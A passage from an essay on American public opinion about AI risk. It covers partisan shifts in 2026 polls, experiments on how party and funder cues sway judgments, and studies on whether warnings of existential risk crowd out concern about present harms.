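| Early June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Late June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The gap between the parties on the speed of AI development was 5 points in June and 22 points in September. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown that September, so Republicans may have followed his lead. But the two polls came from different pollsters and used different wording, and YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so some of the change may not be real. Pew's surveys are a safer guide because they repeat the same question. In those, Democrats became more concerned between 2025 and June 2026, while Republicans hardly changed.

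In both periods, the party out of the White House was more worried. Both parties had seen much the same technology improve, so the technology alone cannot explain the switch. The parties also switched on trust in the government. Democrats are now less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

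Shifts in how much partisans worry about AI may reflect more than blind loyalty, because how dangerous AI is depends partly on who controls the government. A Democrat who expects the Trump administration to leave AI companies alone has good reason to worry more about the same systems than under Biden, and a Republican who thought Biden's officials would use AI to control speech had good reason to worry then. Attitudes to the industry may also matter. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but had moved apart by 2026.

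Worry about AI has become more partisan, but both parties still lean the same way. Even in September, most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differed more over the environment and competition with other countries. They seem to disagree more about the risk of falling behind other countries than about the risk of losing control of AI. Thirty-nine per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party.

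The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, thinks the public is "waiting to see what politicians will do". If he is right, many people's views on AI don't yet follow party lines, and politicians could still influence them.

### Cues from parties, funders and companies

Experiments on other subjects show how strongly political parties can influence opinion. In studies published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge either a generous or a strict welfare plan. When he did not mention parties, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When he told them which party supported a plan, they tended to side with their own party whatever the plan contained, and they believed they had judged it on its merits. But in experiments John Bullock published in 2011, giving people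 more information about a policy affected their opinions at least as much as party labels did.

Researchers could test whether political endorsements change opinions about AI policy by showing everyone the same proposal for licensing powerful models and telling some people that Trump supports it, others that Democratic leaders do, and others nothing. If the groups differ only in what they are told, any difference in their opinions is caused by the endorsement. An ordinary poll cannot show this, because people choose their party partly for its positions.

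A similar method can show how knowing who paid for a study affects people's judgment of it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The summaries named the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, or named no funder. The doctors had less confidence in trials that a company had funded and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. They discounted well-designed trials as well as poor ones. Some discount was reasonable, given the funding effect in real drug trials, but readers who know who funds an AI researcher may likewise dismiss good work along with bad.

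The effect of a warning from an AI company is harder to predict. Readers may take it as advertising or as a reluctant admission. Quinnipiac University found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet most agreed with Amodei's advice. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

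Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too fast before the warnings of September 2026. YouGov put the share at 71 per cent in May. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also hardly changed, from 55 per cent in Quinnipiac's March poll to 53 per cent in September. The September warnings may have changed what people feared most or how strongly they felt, and earlier warnings may have contributed to the opinion. Researchers could test whom people believe by attributing the same warning to Amodei, to a university scientist and to an anonymous writer.

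### Does one fear crowd out another?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of extinction is a distraction, and told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked in reply why we should not care about both.

According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), talk of extinction distracts from present harms only if it has certain effects, such as attracting investment in AI and making technology executives more prominent, and those effects then draw attention away from present harms. Both steps are open to dispute. The release of ChatGPT could have increased both investment and fear without either causing the other, and more investment might even lead people to notice more present harms. But the paper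 accepts that executives could distract the public if they spoke only about future systems and played down the harm their current ones do.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how concerned they were about different risks.

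The existential headlines increased concern about catastrophe, but concern about immediate harms stayed high. Participants in general worried much more about the immediate harms. Hoes does not seem to have wanted to defend the loss-of-control theory. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her calling the theory's scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. Sympathy for the theory is therefore less likely to have biased the study.

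Headlines in an experiment are limited exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the views people report a few minutes later may not last. People can also act on different worries from the ones they report. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners have a practical reason to want accurate results about which messages work. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, people who fear losing control of AI may attract more support by talking about present harms, so the two concerns need not compete for attention.

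The experiments also leave open whether crowding out happens inside institutions. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but a committee that has time for 20 hearings must drop one to add another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

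Even when time and money are limited, attention to extinction risk does not necessarily displace work on present harms. A new hearing on loss of control over AI might replace one on farm subsidies. To learn whether crowding out is common, researchers would need to count the hearings, enforcement staff and grants devoted to present harms before and after fear of extinction spread in 2023, and find out what officials and funders had planned to do.
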